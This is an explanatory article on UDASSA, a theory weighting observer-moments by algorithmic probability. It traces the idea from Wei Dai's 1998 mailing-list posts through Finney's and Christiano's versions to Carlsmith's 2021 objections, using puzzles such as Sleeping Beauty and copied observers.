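# UDASSA: weighting observer-moments by the length of their shortest descriptions

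## Wei Dai's 1998 proposal and the rival rules for locating yourself

The universe may contain many observers, some in situations you could not tell apart from your own. UDASSA is a theory of how likely you are to be one of them rather than another. In UDASSA, each moment of experience is a string of bits, and your chance of having that experience is proportional to the chance that a computer running a random program would print that string. Random bits are far more likely to spell out a given short program than a given long one, so an experience that a short program can produce gets much more weight than one that needs a long program.

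The computer scientist Wei Dai developed the idea on the everything-list, a mailing list he founded for people interested in the hypothesis that all possible universes exist. His invitation to the list, *ANNOUNCE: the "everything" mailing list* (Dai, 1998), already included the question of what prior distribution a person should have over the universe they are in. If every universe exists, we can't explain an orderly world by saying that disorderly ones are unreal, so the explanation has to come from some weighting of the universes. Another member, Hal Finney, later came up with the name UDASSA, short for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption".

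### The universal distribution

Take a universal Turing machine (UTM), an abstract computer that can run any program, and feed it random bits, one coin toss per bit. The chance that the tosses spell out a particular program p, of length |p|, is 2^(−|p|). The weight of a string x is therefore

m(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over every program p that outputs x.

The machine accepts only self-delimiting programs, meaning that no program is a prefix of another, so the weights of all strings sum to at most 1. The function m is called the universal distribution or universal prior.

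The shortest program dominates the sum. If the shortest program for x has 100 bits, a 120-bit program for x adds about a millionth as much. Longer programs are more numerous, but the coding theorem guarantees that the sum m(x) stays within a constant factor of 2^(−K(x)), where K(x), the Kolmogorov complexity of x, is the length of its shortest program.

The choice of UTM is arbitrary, but its effect on the weights is bounded. Any UTM U can imitate any other UTM V by first reading an interpreter of some fixed length c. Every program for V then becomes a program for U that is c bits longer, so U's weight for a string is at least 2^(−c) times V's weight. The same argument applies with U and V swapped. The factor does not depend on the string, but it can be enormous (an interpreter of 1,000 bits allows a factor of 2^1000), which is why the choice of machine came up again as an objection.

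### Self-sampling and self-indication

The universal distribution covers all strings and on its own has nothing to do with observers. Finney's undated *Summary of UDASSA* connects it to them through the observer-moment, a slice of someone's conscious experience too short to contain any perceptible change. Issa Rice's wiki page *UDASSA* suggests picturing the encoding as a scan of a brain at one instant, stored in a standard format as a long string of bits. Under the absolute self-selection assumption (ASSA), you regard your present observer-moment as a random draw from all observer-moments, weighted by their measure. ASSA doesn't specify the measure, and UDASSA uses m.

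The two better-known rules treat you as a random draw from the observers within a world. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom formulated, you reason as if you were drawn at random from your reference class (the observers you count as relevantly like you) in whichever world is actual. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), you also weight each possible world by the number of observers in it who could be you.

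SSA and SIA give different answers in a test case that Dai put to Bostrom in *Re: reasoning under computational limitations* (Dai 1999). A machine computes a very remote digit of pi, then creates one person if the digit is odd and ten if it is even. You are one of the people created. Dai chose a digit of pi to avoid having to say what makes a coin "fair". Under SSA, your existence is no evidence either way, so odd and even stay at 1/2 each. Under SIA, even gets 10/11. Now suppose you learn that you were the first person the machine made. That was certain if the digit is odd and had a one-in-ten chance if it is even, so SSA raises the probability of odd to 10/11, while SIA returns it to 1/2. The doomsday argument uses an SSA calculation of the same form to infer from our early place in human history that there will probably not be very many more humans, and SIA cancels that inference.

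### Four measures

In *possibilities for I and Q* (9 June 1998), Dai asks for a probability measure Q over I, the set of all "observer-instants" (his word for observer-moments), and lists four candidates.

1. The string rule: an observer-moment's weight is the universal prior of its own string.
2. The program rule: the weight goes to the inputs that make a UTM output an observer-moment, and all inputs sharing an opening of length l get 2^(−l) between them.
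3. The full-weight rule: an observer-moment is a pair, a world w and an index j saying which moment in w it is, and its weight is the universal prior of w, whatever j is and however many other moments w contains.
4. The shared-weight rule: the same pair gets the universal prior of w divided by N(w), the number of observer-moments in w.

The string rule and the program rule agree about the present. The total weight of the inputs that produce an experience is the sum of 2^(−l) over all the programs that output it, which is m again. *White Rabbits, Measure and Max*, another post to the list, illustrates why the weight falls off this way. It treats every string as infinite, with the first n bits carrying information and the rest being "don't care" bits, so the strings that agree on those n bits make up a fraction 2^(−n) of the whole. Together, these two rules became UDASSA. Dai thought the program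 rule might be better for going further and saying what "I will observe X" means, presumably because programs offer more structure than bare strings for linking one moment of a life to the next. He did not regard that as a matter of prediction, since he could only ever have evidence about his current experience and his memories.

Dai immediately rejected the full-weight rule, which resembles SIA in that a world's total weight grows with its population. He objected that "counting worlds", which have very short descriptions but contain vast numbers of observer-moments, would dominate. For example, a program that counts through all the binary numbers will eventually write out every string, including the ones that encode you. A finite world could consist of one observer-moment repeated 2^1000 times. Writing down the number 1,000 takes perhaps twenty bits, so the repetition cuts the world's prior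 by a factor of about a million while multiplying its population by 2^1000. More repetitions can give even larger weights, and the total has no upper limit, so the weights cannot be scaled to add up to 1 even among finite worlds.

The shared-weight rule resembles SSA and avoids this because each world's total weight stays fixed at its prior. Dai granted that the rule might be easier to interpret intuitively, but objected that it needs N(w) to be finite, as the full-weight rule does, and that it is more sensitive to what one counts as an observer. If you decide that mice count, N(w) rises in every world with mice, and your weight there drops relative to your weight in worlds without them. Under the string rule, counting mice adds strings to the set but doesn't change the ratio between the weights of any two human observer-moments.

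Some explainers present the shared-weight rule as if it were UDASSA. CodeSOTA's *UDASSA*, an interactive web page, defines your probability of being a specific observer as the algorithmic probability of the world divided by the number of observers in it. Further down the page, making a copy of you divides your measure. In Finney's *Summary of UDASSA*, by contrast, more exact copies of a pattern mean more measure. Paul Christiano, who later arrived at the same theory independently, explained the difference between the two approaches in a passage that Rice quotes. The usual practice is to pick a universe with a complexity prior and then count the beings in it, whereas he proposed to "apply a complexity prior to our experiences directly".

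The two rules can give the same weights, which may be the source of the confusion. A program that outputs an observer-moment often has two parts, one that simulates a world and another, the locator, that finds the moment in it. Suppose the world's program is 100 bits long and the world contains 1,024 observer-moments. The shared-weight rule gives each moment a weight of 2^(−110). UDASSA gives the same weight if every locator is 10 bits long, because the world program and locator then total 110 bits. But locators can differ in length, and under UDASSA a moment that is easier to find, with a 5-bit locator, gets 32 times as much weight.

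### Sleeping Beauty

The standard puzzle for comparing such rules is Sleeping Beauty. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and Tuesday, and erase her memory in between. She doesn't know which day it is when she wakes, and must decide what probability to give to heads. "Halfers" answer 1/2 and "thirders" answer 1/3.

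Let the heads world and the tails world have the same prior, w, and suppose at first that the awakenings are their only observer-moments. For UDASSA, let k be the full length of the program that outputs the heads awakening.

| Rule | Weight of the heads awakening | Weight of each tails awakening | Probability of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weight | w | w | 1/3 |
| Shared weight | w | w/2 | 1/2 |
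| UDASSA, equally long locators | 2^(−k) | 2^(−k) | 1/3 |
| UDASSA, one extra bit for each tails awakening | 2^(−k) | 2^(−k−1) | 1/2 |

The shared-weight answer changes once the world contains other people, because Dai's N(w) counts them too. With M further observer-moments in each world, the probability of heads, given that you are Beauty waking up, is (M + 2)/(3M + 4). That is 1/2 when M is zero, about 0.35 when M is 10, and practically 1/3 for any populated planet.

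In the Sleeping Beauty problem, UDASSA's answer depends on the lengths of the locators. Rice works through both the halfer and thirder cases and leaves open which is right. In the halfer version, one bit picks heads or tails, and a tails world then needs a second bit for the first or second awakening. Half of all random bit strings begin with the code for heads, and a quarter begin with the code for each tails awakening. The thirder version requires the locator for a Tuesday awakening to be as short as the one for the only awakening in a heads world. That seems reasonable if the locator is a set of coordinates in a large universe, since a Tuesday timestamp is about as long as a Monday one. If the locator is instead a description such as "the time Beauty wakes up", the tails world needs the extra bit. Other values are also possible. For example, if only the Tuesday awakening needs an extra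 bit, the probability of heads is 2/5. UDASSA alone therefore doesn't settle the dispute between halfers and thirders, and getting a probability from it requires knowing something about the shortest programs.

Rice also raises a more basic difficulty. Beauty cannot tell the awakenings apart, so they may all be the same string. If so, m assigns that string a single weight, which doesn't give a probability for the coin. Rice suggests changing the story so that a part of Beauty's brain she has no conscious access to stores an index of the awakening. One can also keep the story unchanged, add up the weights of the programs that output the string by simulating a heads world, and divide by m of the string to get the probability of heads. Dai's program rule is listed separately because it allows this calculation. It assigns weights to programs, and programs that output the same string can simulate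 worlds where the coin landed differently.

### Infinitely many observers

Dai also wanted unequal weights because no uniform probability distribution exists over a countably infinite set, a point he argued at length with Bostrom on the Extropians mailing list in the spring of 1999. If each observer gets probability zero, the total is zero, and if each gets the same positive probability, however small, the total is infinite. "The universe may contain an infinite number of observers," Dai (1999) wrote on 7 April, but in that case "I can't be equally likely to be any of them". Cosmologists face a version of this problem. *Uniform probability in cosmology* (Wenmackers 2023) connects it with the "measure problem" of inflation theory, the difficulty of assigning probabilities to the many pocket universes that the theory implies.

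Two days earlier, in the same thread, Dai (1999) had offered a bet to show what goes wrong. You stand to win or lose a dollar, and infinitely many people are in your position, arranged in a sequence of 1 winner, 2 losers, 4 winners, 8 losers, and so on. The average payoff along the sequence is −1/3 after 3 people, +3/7 after 7, −1/3 again after 15, and about +0.35 after 31. It swings like this forever, so the bet has no expected value. Dai's solution was to make you more likely, a priori, to be near some preferred position, with the Big Bang as the natural candidate. The only other solution he saw, in a message of 4 April (Dai, 1999), was a universe that repeats itself in every infinite dimension.

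Bostrom (1999), replying on 8 April, disputed both the problem and the proposed solution. He suggested that one might use nonstandard analysis, which allows infinitely small numbers, to give each hypothesis "I am the nth human" an infinitesimal probability. He also asked what could justify a preferred point, since if everyone believes they are probably near it and more people live elsewhere, more people will be wrong than if they had used ordinary self-sampling.

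The second objection is a good one, and it applies to more than the Big Bang. Any ordinary probability distribution over an infinite list of people puts 99 percent of its weight on some finite group, so infinitely many people who trust it will be almost certain they are in that group and be wrong. This is also true of UDASSA, whose weights have a finite sum because they shrink for observer-moments that are hard to specify. UDASSA replaces an arbitrary point in space with a general measure of simplicity, but that measure depends on an arbitrary choice of UTM. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much one minds Bostrom's infinitely many mistaken people, and on whether infinitesimals can do better. Infinitesimal weights alone do not fix Dai's bet, because the answer still depends on where along the line one stops counting.

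SIA has its own problem with infinity. Bostrom had pointed out that if ten times as many people make a hypothesis ten times as probable, then your existence makes it certain that there are infinitely many people, provided that the prior probability of this was above zero. On 3 April, Dai (1999) accepted the tenfold ratio for his version of SIA when all observers have equal measure.

### Does a copy add measure?

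By then Dai had moved from listing measures to asking what they should apply to. In *consciousness based on information or computation?*, posted to the everything-list on 14 January, Dai (1999) compares three set-ups. In the first, one computer runs an AI program, which we assume to be conscious. In the second, two computers run the same program independently on the same inputs, which should contribute twice as much to the measure of the experience. In the third, one computer runs the program and another only copies the first one's state after every operation. If consciousness is based on computation, the copier adds nothing, because only one computation takes place. If it is based on information, the copier doubles the contribution, because two copies of the AI's state exist at every moment.

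Dai leaned towards information because nobody had a formal definition of when a physical system "instantiates" a computation, and so nobody could say how often a computation is instantiated. *The implementation problem* (Mallah, 1999) quotes this argument from his message of 15 January. Jacques Mallah, a graduate student on the list, replied that we also lack a definition of when a physical system contains the proper information.

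One list member hoped to avoid counting and held that it matters only whether a mind's program runs at all. Dai answered that, if everything exists, this would give every conscious experience the same measure, and there could be only finitely many of them. *Re: consciousness based on information or computation?* (1999) responded that measure might vary without any copies, as in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, where each branch has a weight.

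Rice's *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* tentatively dates the first statement of what became UDASSA to 21 January, in this same thread. Hal Finney (1999) paraphrased the proposal in a message of 30 January and explained how it deals with Mallah's kind of worry. A tiny counting program produces every possible mind, which raises the question of why we aren't its products. The proposal's answer is that each such mind is buried in garbage, so its description must also include the information needed to find it. The same reasoning applies to a vat of water. Some subset of its billions of molecular collisions matches the firing pattern of Finney's neurons, but a program that picks out the right collisions would practically have to contain a simulation of his brain, so the vat's contribution to his mind is vanishingly small. Finney noted that this replaces the question "is this system conscious?"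 with "how much does this system contribute to a given mind?", and he found it somewhat odd that surrounding noise should affect something as inward as thought.

On this approach, the copying computer does add measure. Its memory is a second place where a short program can find the string, and if the string is as easy to find there as in the first place, its measure doubles. Finney had been uneasy about this. In a message of 27 January (Finney, 1999), he imagined taking a high-resolution X-ray of his brain, which would raise the measure of that instant before it fell again in the next. He asked whether he would notice spending more time there. Dai (1999) replied the next day that you cannot directly experience your measure. He had earlier compared it to the odds of being dealt a hand of cards, which help explain why you hold those cards but are of no use in playing them. Mallah (1999) took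 the computationalist side, holding that only functional copies count towards *effective probability*, so an X-ray adds nothing to it.

Bostrom described a row of memory chips, each holding the state of a simulated brain at one time step. He presumed that we would want to deny that such a row is conscious, since no chip causes the next. In *Re: Computability of consciousness*, Dai (1999) replied that he believed even one of those chips, on its own, could give rise to a conscious experience, and that the pattern of bits inside it was enough.

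## Finney's version, Dai's rejection and Christiano's revival, 1999 to 2011

Bruno Marchal had asked members of the everything-list to sum up their favourite version of the idea that everything exists. Finney answered in July 2005, in *UD + ASSA* (Finney, 2005), with the theory Dai had sketched six years earlier. Finney used the universal distribution to describe what exists and the self-selection assumption to describe, roughly, how we relate to it. He said he was more confident in the first.

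In Finney's view, only information exists, and integers, universes, computer programs, observers and observer-moments are all information objects. The universal distribution m gives each object its measure, and exact copies add to that measure. He chose this distribution because it is "dominant". For any rival weighting μ that a computer can approximate from below, there is a constant c above zero such that m(x) ≥ c·μ(x) for every string x. So an object that a rival theory weights heavily keeps at least a fixed fraction of that weight under m.

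Finney linked measure to experience with a rule he admitted was vague: "You are more likely to be a high measure information object." Taken literally, the rule implies that you should expect to be the number 3, which has a far shorter description than any human. Finney replied that being a table or a number is too remote from anything we call consciousness, so we should compare only objects of roughly our own nature and complexity. This restriction reintroduces a reference class, although a fairly harmless one, as the example of counting mice showed. He left open how you get from being one object to being the next.

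### The universe and the locator

A recording of an observer-moment might fill gigabytes, so a program that simply contained the recording would have almost no weight. Finney strongly suspected that most of our measure comes from much shorter programs with two parts, one that generates a universe where observers evolve and one that locates an observer in it.

The locator can be short. The observable universe has a volume of about 4 × 10^80 cubic metres and a brain about a thousandth of a cubic metre, so picking out one brain-sized region takes about 280 bits. Picking out one tenth of a second from the time since the Big Bang takes another 62. The locator must also contain instructions for reading a brain state off the matter in that region, and critics later doubted that these would be short. Finney guessed that the whole locator would take under 1,000 bits.

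He put the same idea another way in *Problems with the Universal Distribution* (Finney, 2005), written five days after the first post. A universe's contribution to an observer-moment's measure is the universe's own measure multiplied by the fraction of its resources that the moment takes up. Something that fills 2^(−340) of space and time takes about 340 bits to find.

Finney drew eight predictions from this, some of which follow directly from program length. The laws of physics and the initial conditions should fit into a fairly simple program, and a much simpler program should not produce observers nearly as easily. The universe should not be much bigger than it needs to be for humans to exist, because doubling its volume without adding observers adds one bit to each observer's coordinates and halves their measure. Small or fast minds lose measure in the same way. A mind that occupies a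 thousandth of the volume takes about ten more bits to locate, so you should be surprised to find yourself one of these minds unless they outnumber ordinary minds by about a thousand to one.

The theory also predicts that there should not be vastly more aliens than humans, or vastly more people in the whole future than are alive today. If aliens outnumbered us a million to one and their locators were as long as ours, they would have nearly all the measure, and a random draw would almost never produce a human.

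But the length of the locator doesn't establish this second group. Two universes could be equally simple, the same size and identical up to today, with one going on to contain a thousand times as many people. If locators are coordinates, the program for your present moment is equally long in both, so finding yourself here favours neither. It favours the emptier future only if the locator is a position in a numbered list of observers, because a list a thousand times as long needs about ten more bits per entry. Finney was relying on the broader idea that a good theory should make our own situation typical, which is as disputable here as in the doomsday argument.

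### Finney's own list of problems

In the same post, Finney acknowledged problems with the theory. One is that nobody can compute m. One can approximate it by running more and more programs for longer and longer, and Finney wondered whether anyone had bounds on the error. No general procedure can shrink a known error to zero, since that would amount to computing m. While writing, he noticed a worse problem. If measure determines what we experience, then we experience the effects of an uncomputable formula, yet he had argued the day before that nobody can interact with an actual infinity.

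He also worried about the choice of UTM. One machine may give more measure to the pattern in which a coin lands heads, and another to the pattern in which it lands tails. "They can't both be right," he wrote. He hoped that some machine would one day stand out as the obvious choice, but conceded that this was relatively unlikely.

Dai had raised a third difficulty two days before. In *is induction unformalizable?* (Dai, 2005), aliens offer to sell Earth black boxes that solve the halting problem, which means they can tell whether any given program will ever stop, something no ordinary computer can do. The sample box passes every test, but the AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud runs on UD+ASSA and insists that the box's correct answers were luck.

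Dai calculated how strongly the AI would doubt the box. Solving the halting problem for all programs up to S bits long is equivalent to knowing the first S bits of Chaitin's Omega, a number whose digits no program can compress. The AI therefore starts by giving a probability of about 2^(−S) that the box works for programs up to that length. Even after tests confirm that the box works up to some enormous S, the AI gives a probability of only 2^(−100) that it works up to S + 100, although a person would have started to trust it long before then.

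Finney replied a day later that anyone who really accepts the universal distribution should conclude that the aliens are cheating. He thought evidence about the distribution should come more from mathematics and logic than from experience. By the next day he listed the case among the theory's problems, because we would have to be absolutely certain that such boxes are impossible. The second response seems better, because a prior that no run of successful tests can shift is a poor model of learning, even if no such box ever turns up.

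The last problem, which Finney also credited to Dai, comes from quantum mechanics. In the many-worlds interpretation, the universe splits at every quantum event, so a locator must specify which branch the observer is in. Even with only one two-way split per nanosecond since the Big Bang, this would take about 4 × 10^26 bits. Writing out the observer-moment directly would take far fewer, so the two-part program would lose its whole advantage.

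Finney saw two ways out and liked neither very much. Perhaps most branches somehow contain us, the same people, so there is little to specify. Or perhaps many-worlds is false and our measure comes from universes where each quantum event has a single outcome. This second option works only if the outcomes come from a pseudorandom number generator with a short seed, because the program would have to contain every outcome if they were truly random. Everything that has ever happened would then have been settled before the Big Bang. Finney enjoyed the irony of a multiverse theory refuting many-worlds, but he knew of no rival interpretation that he found truly coherent.

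### Dai's die

Dai had earlier claimed that self-sampling was incorrect, but he withdrew the claim in *SSA and game theory* (Dai, 2002) after deciding that he had neglected the game theory between copies whose choices interact. He criticized self-sampling again on 26 September 2007, in two posts on why he had abandoned UDASSA.

The first, *against UD+ASSA, part 1* (Dai, 2007), puts you inside a computer simulation run by a mad scientist. You can't escape, but he will support your spouse and children if you win a game. He throws a fair ten-sided die, and you must guess whether it landed on 0. If it did, he makes 90 extra copies of you before you answer. The copies are identical and deterministic, so they all give the same answer.

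One of the ten outcomes, 0, contains 91 copies of you, and the other nine contain one each, so under ASSA the probability that the die shows 0 is 91/100. Dai would still answer "not 0", because that answer supports his family in nine times as many universes and the number of copies doesn't affect the outcome he cares about.

Finney objected that people's ignoring the probability in Dai's example doesn't show it is wrong, because they would also ignore it in a case where it is plainly right. If the copies ran on for hours or days until they were 91 different people, he thought, it would be compelling to believe that you were in the larger group, but you would still answer "not 0" for your family's sake. Dai agreed about the choice but asked why anyone should then bother with the probability, since we can always choose well by thinking directly about the measures of outcomes.

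Another list member, Stathis Papaioannou, pointed out that the case depends on the scientist copying you but not your family. If each copy instead received a prize for itself, answering "0" would reward 91 copies and "not 0" only nine.

Finney was right that the experiment doesn't refute the probability of 0.91, because you can also count how much each copy's answer achieves. When the die shows 0, 91 identical answers produce one payment, so each copy is credited with a ninety-first of it. The two options are then worth 0.91 × 1/91 = 0.01 and 0.09 × 1 = 0.09, the nine-to-one ratio Dai wanted. But the calculation multiplies by the number of copies and then divides by it, which rather supports Dai's question about why one should bother.

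Dai reposted both messages in 2019 as "UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA", and a reader of the repost doubted that UDASSA gives 0.91. If the locator first finds the simulation and then picks out one of the 91 copies, the second step takes about 6.5 extra bits. The copies together then weigh no more than one uncopied person, and the probability of 0 falls back to 0.1. If the coordinates are equally long for every person, copied or not, the probability is 0.91 again. As with Sleeping Beauty, the answer depends on what the shortest programs look like, so the die tests ASSA more than it tests the universal distribution.

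### From measure to caring

In the second post, *against UD+ASSA, part 2* (Dai, 2007), Dai argued against the universal distribution. There are infinitely many UTMs, and he could not imagine what a justification for preferring one would look like. He also objected that computation is only a small part of mathematics, which had struck him while reading a textbook on computability by Hartley Rogers. Unless we are certain that uncomputable structures don't exist, he argued, we should give them some weight in our decisions.

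He had tried to fix this by defining an object's complexity as the length of its shortest description in formal set theory instead of its shortest program. That covers halting oracles, but someone still has to choose the set theory, and a device that could decide the truth of every set-theoretic statement would still get zero.

Dai then argued that we don't need an objective measure. ASSA used the measure for sampling, and he had just argued against sampling. We still need weights for the outcomes that depend on our decisions, but these can express how much we care about each outcome, so they may differ from person to person.

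Dai still called UD+ASSA a stepping stone to a more general rationality that looks "very alien to us". He worried that someone would build the stepping stone into an AI, which would then believe that nothing uncomputable can exist, whatever it observed. Marchal found this mysterious, since even a simple formal system such as Peano arithmetic can prove that uncomputable things exist. But proving theorems about uncomputable functions wouldn't help Dai's AI unless it could also give weight to the hypothesis that a black box in front of it implements one.

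The more general approach appeared in August 2009, in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009), and became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). Dai imagines an AI with source code S and an input X that holds all its memories and sensory data. The AI has a list of programs that might be our universe, and preferences about how they run. It looks for every place where those programs call S on X, estimates what would follow from each possible output, and picks the output with the best consequences overall. It never uses X to revise the probabilities of the programs.

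The die game has ten equally weighted runs of the world. One run calls S 91 times and the other nine call it once each, but S returns the same answer every time. Answering "not 0" supports the family in nine runs, and answering "0" supports it in one. The AI doesn't have to work out which copy it is, but it does have to estimate the consequences of its output. Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition" subroutine for this without saying how to build one.

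Dai returned to the weights that December in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (Dai, 2009), which considers four interpretations. Only one possible world may be real, with probabilities expressing our beliefs about which one it is. All may be real, with probabilities expressing our beliefs about which one we are in. Worlds may also be real to different degrees, or the weights may represent how much we care about each world. Every version needs an arbitrary starting point, because a prior based on a UTM depends on which UTM somebody picked. Dai leaned towards the interpretation based on caring because we are allowed to have arbitrary values.

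A commenter asked why, in that case, we shouldn't care only about worlds where everything turns out as we wish. Dai replied that people don't have such values, since they wouldn't start putting all their money into lottery tickets even if shown a watertight proof that all possible worlds are real. This explains why nobody adopts wishful weights, but it doesn't make those weights a mistake. On Dai's later view, we bring a preference for simple worlds to the evidence, and someone who lacks it hasn't overlooked any fact.

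### Christiano and the splitting computer

Paul Christiano reached the same theory independently and set it out in *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* on 2 April 2011. Dai commented that this had been his main approach until he gave it up for UDT. Christiano added a note crediting Dai and saying that his own post seemed to contribute only a more concrete plan for calculating quantum probabilities. A second post followed on 11 April (Rice, *UDASSA*).

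Christiano wanted a probability distribution over experiences, which Dai had learned to do without. He reasoned that humans have built-in preferences between gambles but no built-in way to compare universes full of copies. The distribution would turn choices between such universes into choices between gambles. He thought UDASSA had serious shortcomings, but it was the only framework he would have felt comfortable using for a real decision.

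His best argument for it concerns a computer two atoms thick that is running a simulation of you. Slicing it down the middle gives two computers, each one atom thick and running the same simulation. If the thick computer counted only as much as one thin one, slicing it would double the amount of you, and someone would have to say when the doubling happens. It might happen when the layers stop touching, or earlier, when each could have run alone. It is also hard to say whether two separate thin computers would become one again if they periodically checked each other and self-destructed if they disagreed.

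UDASSA avoids the question. If the program that finds a one-atom layer is L bits long, that layer contributes 2^(−L) of measure. The thick computer has two layers, each found by a program of that length, so it contributes 2 × 2^(−L). Cutting it leaves two thin computers that contribute 2^(−L) each, so the total is unchanged. One can also treat the thick computer as a single target that is twice as big and takes L − 1 bits to find. The cut then doubles the number of targets and adds one bit to the description of each. Building a second computer out of new matter does add measure.

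The drawback is that two simulations can be identical step for step and yet have different weights because one runs on hardware with thicker parts. Christiano had come to consider this a good thing, since his earlier way of counting simulations had turned out to be wildly inconsistent.

Dai pressed Christiano on this by asking whether he would really be indifferent between two offers from the keeper of his simulation. One is to move him from a two-atom computer to a one-atom computer, and the other is to toss a coin and shut him down if it lands heads. Each option halves his expected measure. Someone who treats measure as a degree of caring can prefer one offer to the other, because our values don't have to be as simple as possible.

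Another commenter thought the theory need not have this consequence. A locator could find the computer at an early stage and then follow it through time. If a layer later flakes off, the program can follow what is left with hardly any change. If the computer divides into two working halves, the program needs one more bit to specify which half to follow, so splitting still divides the measure. This works well for a computer that loses layers, but it is less clear that it covers Dai's case, where the keeper moves you to a different machine and the program has to identify the same mind in new hardware. Thickness also still matters when the program first has to find the computer.

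### Quantum probabilities

Quantum mechanics assigns each possible outcome a number called an amplitude. Under the Born rule, the probability of an outcome is the square of its amplitude's size. If every outcome happens in some branch, it is puzzling why squares should matter. If describing a branch took one bit for each two-way split, both branches would get half the weight, whatever their amplitudes.

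Christiano hoped that the theory itself would produce the squares in the Born rule. Once a program has described the whole quantum state, there may be many short ways to specify a given observer-moment, and he hoped their number would depend on the squared size of the part of the state containing that moment. If the theory could not account for the Born rule, he would tentatively reject this version of the multiverse. Dai had suggested instead that structures picked out by a different rule would not be self-aware, but Christiano found this explanation unsatisfying.

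In the second post, Christiano instead built the rule into the locator, as a procedure that computes the quantum state and uses random bits to sample one configuration with probability equal to its squared amplitude. Selecting an outcome of probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits. This also eases Finney's branch problem, because the number of bits depends only on how improbable the observer-moment is, and splits that make no difference to it add none. How improbable any particular human is after billions of years of accidents remains an open question.

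Christiano argued that a locator is simpler if it samples by the square of the amplitude than by its plain size. Quantum evolution can turn a state whose two outcomes have amplitudes 0.6 and 0.8 into one with amplitudes 1 and 0. The squares add up to 1 both before (0.36 + 0.64) and after, but the plain sizes add up to 1.4 before and 1 after, so a program that used them would have to keep rescaling. A program that switched rules just before an experiment would be longer still, so we should expect the Born rule to keep holding.

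Commenters correctly objected that this was not a derivation. Squares fit what we see and are fairly simple, which, as Christiano said, is the usual case for any law of physics. But the first post had offered the Born rule as a test that the theory might fail, and adding the rule to the locator because it fits removes that test. Randall (2014), a doctoral thesis that approaches quantum probability through Solomonoff's work and the Sleeping Beauty problem, also offers no new proof. Randall considers the mathematician Andrew Gleason's existing proof adequate and defends its main assumption, noncontextuality, which says roughly that an outcome's probability doesn't depend on what else one measures.

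### Runs of heads

A commenter thought that ordinary coin flips refute the theory. Ten heads in a row is a simpler string than a jumble such as HTTTTHTHTT. If simpler experiences get more weight, we should see runs of heads more often than chance predicts, and we don't.

Christiano answered that the relevant program describes a lawful universe and then points to him inside it. Making the coins land in a simple pattern doesn't shorten that program, because it still has to specify the ten results. He granted that runs of identical results might get slightly more weight, since "all heads" is a shorter instruction than an arbitrary list, but said that ordinary Solomonoff induction has the same feature. The commenter objected that Solomonoff induction ranks universes and that Christiano was adding a second ranking, of experiences. Christiano replied that he used only one ranking, of explanations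 for his own thoughts.

To estimate the boost, suppose an instruction meaning "these all come up heads" takes 30 bits. Listing ten results takes ten bits whatever they are, so the weight of ten heads is 2^(−10) + 2^(−30), about one part in a million above chance. For a thousand heads, the weight is enormous relative to chance, since chance gives 2^(−1000) and the instruction still takes only 30 bits or a few more. But the total weight from the instruction is still only about one in a billion, so nobody should expect to see a thousand heads.

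## Carlsmith's objections and later responses, from 2021

In November 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published the fullest public examination of UDASSA. He knew people in the San Francisco Bay Area who discussed and believed the theory, but hardly anyone had written the arguments down. Carlsmith was open to the universal distribution being a good prior, even though nobody can compute it and the choice of UTM is arbitrary. But he doubted that it does much to help you work out which observer you are.

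Carlsmith also separated the theory from the metaphysics Finney and Christiano had attached to it, such as the view that only information exists. Someone who believes in ordinary physical objects can still use the universal distribution to predict what they will see. He therefore asked what follows if you just do Solomonoff induction, starting from the universal distribution and updating on your observations.

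### The world and the claw

Carlsmith pictures the locator as a claw that reaches into a simulated world and pulls out one observer's observations. This picture depends on two assumptions. The work-tape assumption is that a machine running the shortest programs for your observations simulates a world and extracts an observer from it. The input-tape assumption is that the program also splits cleanly into a piece for the world and a piece for the claw. Without that split, you can't hold the world fixed and compare two people by the lengths of their locators.

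Finney had argued that generating a universe and finding an observer in it takes fewer bits than writing the observer out directly. Carlsmith found this plausible, but pointed out that there may be many other, undiscovered ways to compress the same observations. One could also argue that the shortest programs must describe an external world, because we really are observers in one and Solomonoff induction converges on the truth. Carlsmith thought this came close to begging the question, because someone who wonders whether Solomonoff induction gets our situation right can't take both premises for granted.

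He was more doubtful about the input-tape assumption, because a program might save bits by using the same code to specify both the laws of physics and a location. Suppose a string s encodes the laws. The instruction "go to the place whose coordinates are s" is very short, since s is already on the tape, so whoever lives there gets far more weight than their neighbours.

Christiano told Carlsmith in conversation that he did not endorse the two assumptions in a straightforward sense, and had not meant his 2011 post that way. Another person present exclaimed that they had based their whole worldview on a misreading of that post. The misreading is understandable, since the post presents the shortest description of Christiano as a pair consisting of a universe and a place to find him in it.

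### The numbered rooms

Carlsmith illustrates what the theory implies if both assumptions hold by imagining that God creates a million people called Joe, all with the same experiences, in white rooms numbered from 1 to 1,000,000. Suppose the shortest claw is "extract the observations of the person in the room with this number", followed by the number in binary. Carlsmith's machine reads three symbols instead of two, so each extra digit divides a program's weight by 3. In binary, 10 is 1010, which is three digits longer than 1, so you are 27 times more likely to be the Joe in room 1 than the Joe in room 10. 1,000,000 has twenty binary digits, so you are over a billion times less likely to be the last Joe than the first.

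Carlsmith calls this "soul magnetism", as if low-numbered Joes attracted souls more strongly. He thinks the idea is silly, but it solves a problem that SIA, the rule that favours worlds with more observers who could be you, can't. If there are infinitely many rooms, you can't give every Joe the same positive probability. Carlsmith's weights give 3^(−n) to each of the 2^(n−1) rooms whose numbers have n binary digits, and they add up to 1. You have a 1/3 chance of being in room 1 and a 1/9 chance of being in each of rooms 2 and 3, however many rooms follow.

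Suppose God tosses a coin and creates a million Joes if it lands heads and infinitely many if it lands tails. Under SIA, you become certain of tails and then can't divide your probability among the rooms. With the numbered rooms, all the Joes beyond the first million together have about 0.03 percent of the weight in the tails world, so the probability of tails rises from 50 percent to about 50.01 percent.

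The same weights weaken the "presumptuous philosopher" argument, which uses SIA to conclude, without any experiment, that the more populous of two cosmologies is almost certainly true. If one world has ten rooms and the other a trillion, SIA favours the larger by a hundred billion to one, while the room-number weights favour it by about 1.35 to 1.

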